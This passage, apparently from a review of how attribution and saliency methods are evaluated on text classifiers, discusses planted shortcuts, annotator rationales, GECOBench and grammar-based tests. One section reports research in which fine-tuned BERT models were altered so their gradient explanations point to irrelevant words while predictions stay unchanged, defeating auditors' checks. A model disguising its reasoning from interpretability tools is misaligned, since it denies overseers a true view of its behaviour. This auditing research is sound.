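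Mariotti and colleagues partly checked this. They repeated one sentence several times in a mosaic and found that the ranking of its words was much the same in each copy, with a similarity of about 0.9 out of 1. They also found no significant effect from reordering the sentences. But copies of one sentence all have the same label, so the repetition test doesn't show how sentences with opposite labels affect each other.

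The labels are a weaker ground truth than a planted cue, because they don't come from the model. Suppose a classifier treats "Spielberg" as positive and a mosaic includes "Spielberg wastes a fine cast". A faithful map would mark "Spielberg" as positive evidence in a negative passage and lose points for it. A method that only looked words up in a list of positive and negative adjectives would probably score well without any access to the classifier.

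### Answers that come from annotators or from the data

Human rationales have a more severe form of the same weakness, because nobody has shown that the model uses the words that annotators marked. Poerner and colleagues give an example from the newsgroup posts, where the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network would probably learn the name as a sign of that topic, and one of their maps highlights it, but the annotator did not mark it. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe planted shortcuts as a controlled ground truth that a human rationale alone can't supply.

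Constructed data can remove the annotators' guesswork but not the underlying problem. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,610 sentences, each written in a female, a male and a non-binary version that differ only in words such as "she" and "her". BERT had to identify the version. Only the changed words indicate the label, so a map's score is the share of its attribution that falls on them.

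IG did best on every version of BERT trained for the test, and LIME and an approximation of Shapley values were also among the strongest methods. But no method matched a simple baseline that doesn't use BERT at all and scores words by how their frequency in the data varies with the label. The baseline did better because the test measures whether a map finds informative words, not whether it reflects the model.

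Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this and use the test partly to look for bias in BERT. If BERT learned in pre-training to associate kitchens with women, it might use "kitchen" as evidence. A faithful map would then highlight the word and get a lower score. Retraining BERT's embeddings on the balanced sentences generally raised the scores, which fits this explanation, although accuracy was already high. A low score can therefore come from the method or the model, and the test alone can't distinguish between the two.

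### Models altered to give misleading maps

A method that finds planted cues in an ordinary BERT may still fail on a model someone has deliberately altered. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) changed fine-tuned BERT models so that their gradients pointed to irrelevant words while their predictions stayed almost the same. The altered sentiment classifier agreed with the original on 99% of texts.

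The basic gradient method ranked the first word of the text highest in 8.3% of cases before the change and 99.5% after it. For IG, the share rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, although a stronger version of the change raised it to 47.8%.

This is possible because a network can be very sensitive to tiny changes in a word that barely affects its final decision. IG is harder to mislead because its scores must add up to the full change in the output from the baseline to the text.

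The result matters most when the person checking a model didn't build it. An auditor looking for gender bias can't rely on gradient maps alone if the developer has a reason to hide that bias. Switching to another kind of method isn't a complete defence either, since Wang and colleagues cite similar attacks on LIME and attention maps.

### Does success on an artificial cue carry over to natural text?

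A planted token is about the easiest evidence for a map to find, because it is decisive, it sits in one or two places, and the model almost always reacts to it. In an ordinary review, the opinion is spread over many words that modify and partly repeat each other. A method could therefore find every "#1" and still divide the credit among those words badly.

An image experiment in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) supports this objection by showing that the design of the cue can decide which method scores best. The researchers built two datasets, one with planted numbers and one with planted stripes, and two fake attribution methods, each based only on where one dataset's cues were. Each fake method did very well on its own dataset and badly on the other. One of them beat the real methods in a removal test on the planted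 data but came last on the original photographs.

A planted cue still supports a narrower but useful claim. Some natural shortcuts, such as numerical ratings in film reviews, resemble planted ones. If a method can't find a token that decides the label, a developer has little reason to trust it to find a shortcut of that kind. But a method might struggle with one overwhelming cue and do better on ordinary text. A failure can also come from one setting rather than the method as a whole, as IG's dependence on its baseline shows.

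Experimenters can also plant a less artificial cue. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that earlier studies covered only extreme shortcuts. They trained GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of reviews and placed the names of real actors in about 0.3% of the training reviews. Replacing the original actor with one linked to negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. The name affected the model's predictions, but the model still used the rest of the review in many cases. Swapping names also leaves a normal sentence, so this check avoids the damage that deletion causes.

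The attribution methods then had to distinguish the planted name from a random one by the size of its score. LIME did this better than IG. Compared with Eshuijs and colleagues' own method, which traces the influence of individual attention heads, LIME did about as well on one measure and worse on another. The researchers did not test the plain gradient with the L2 norm, so it is unclear whether its success on BERT would extend to cues like these.

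Evidence that depends on several parts of the input is harder to plant, because a trained model may learn a different way to solve the task. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this for tabular data by setting the networks' weights by hand, for example so that one input cancels the effect of another. The correct attributions are then known exactly, but the networks are tiny compared with BERT. The paper's text test is closer to a planted shortcut, with a trigger word inserted for a language model to react to.

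Poerner and colleagues also tested maps on natural sentences, using grammar to identify the word that should matter most. They gave networks the words before a verb and had them predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. A good map should usually rank the subject first. When the LSTM's prediction was correct, layer-wise relevance propagation did this 86% of the time. LIMSSE, which did best on hybrid documents, did so only 67% of the time, about the same as always choosing the word just before the verb. Its short spans often can't contain both the subject and the end of the sentence.

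Even here the answer is not always certain. In "few if any events in history", for example, "few" is also a good clue that the verb is plural. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) built a stricter version with 29,000 examples, after finding that an earlier benchmark had marked the wrong words as subjects.

For someone checking a BERT classifier, the most relevant test uses a planted cue like the one they suspect. If they suspect the classifier relies on directors' names, they can plant a name in the training data and see which methods find it. This requires training a new model, so the result shows how the methods behave on a similar model, not on the classifier itself.
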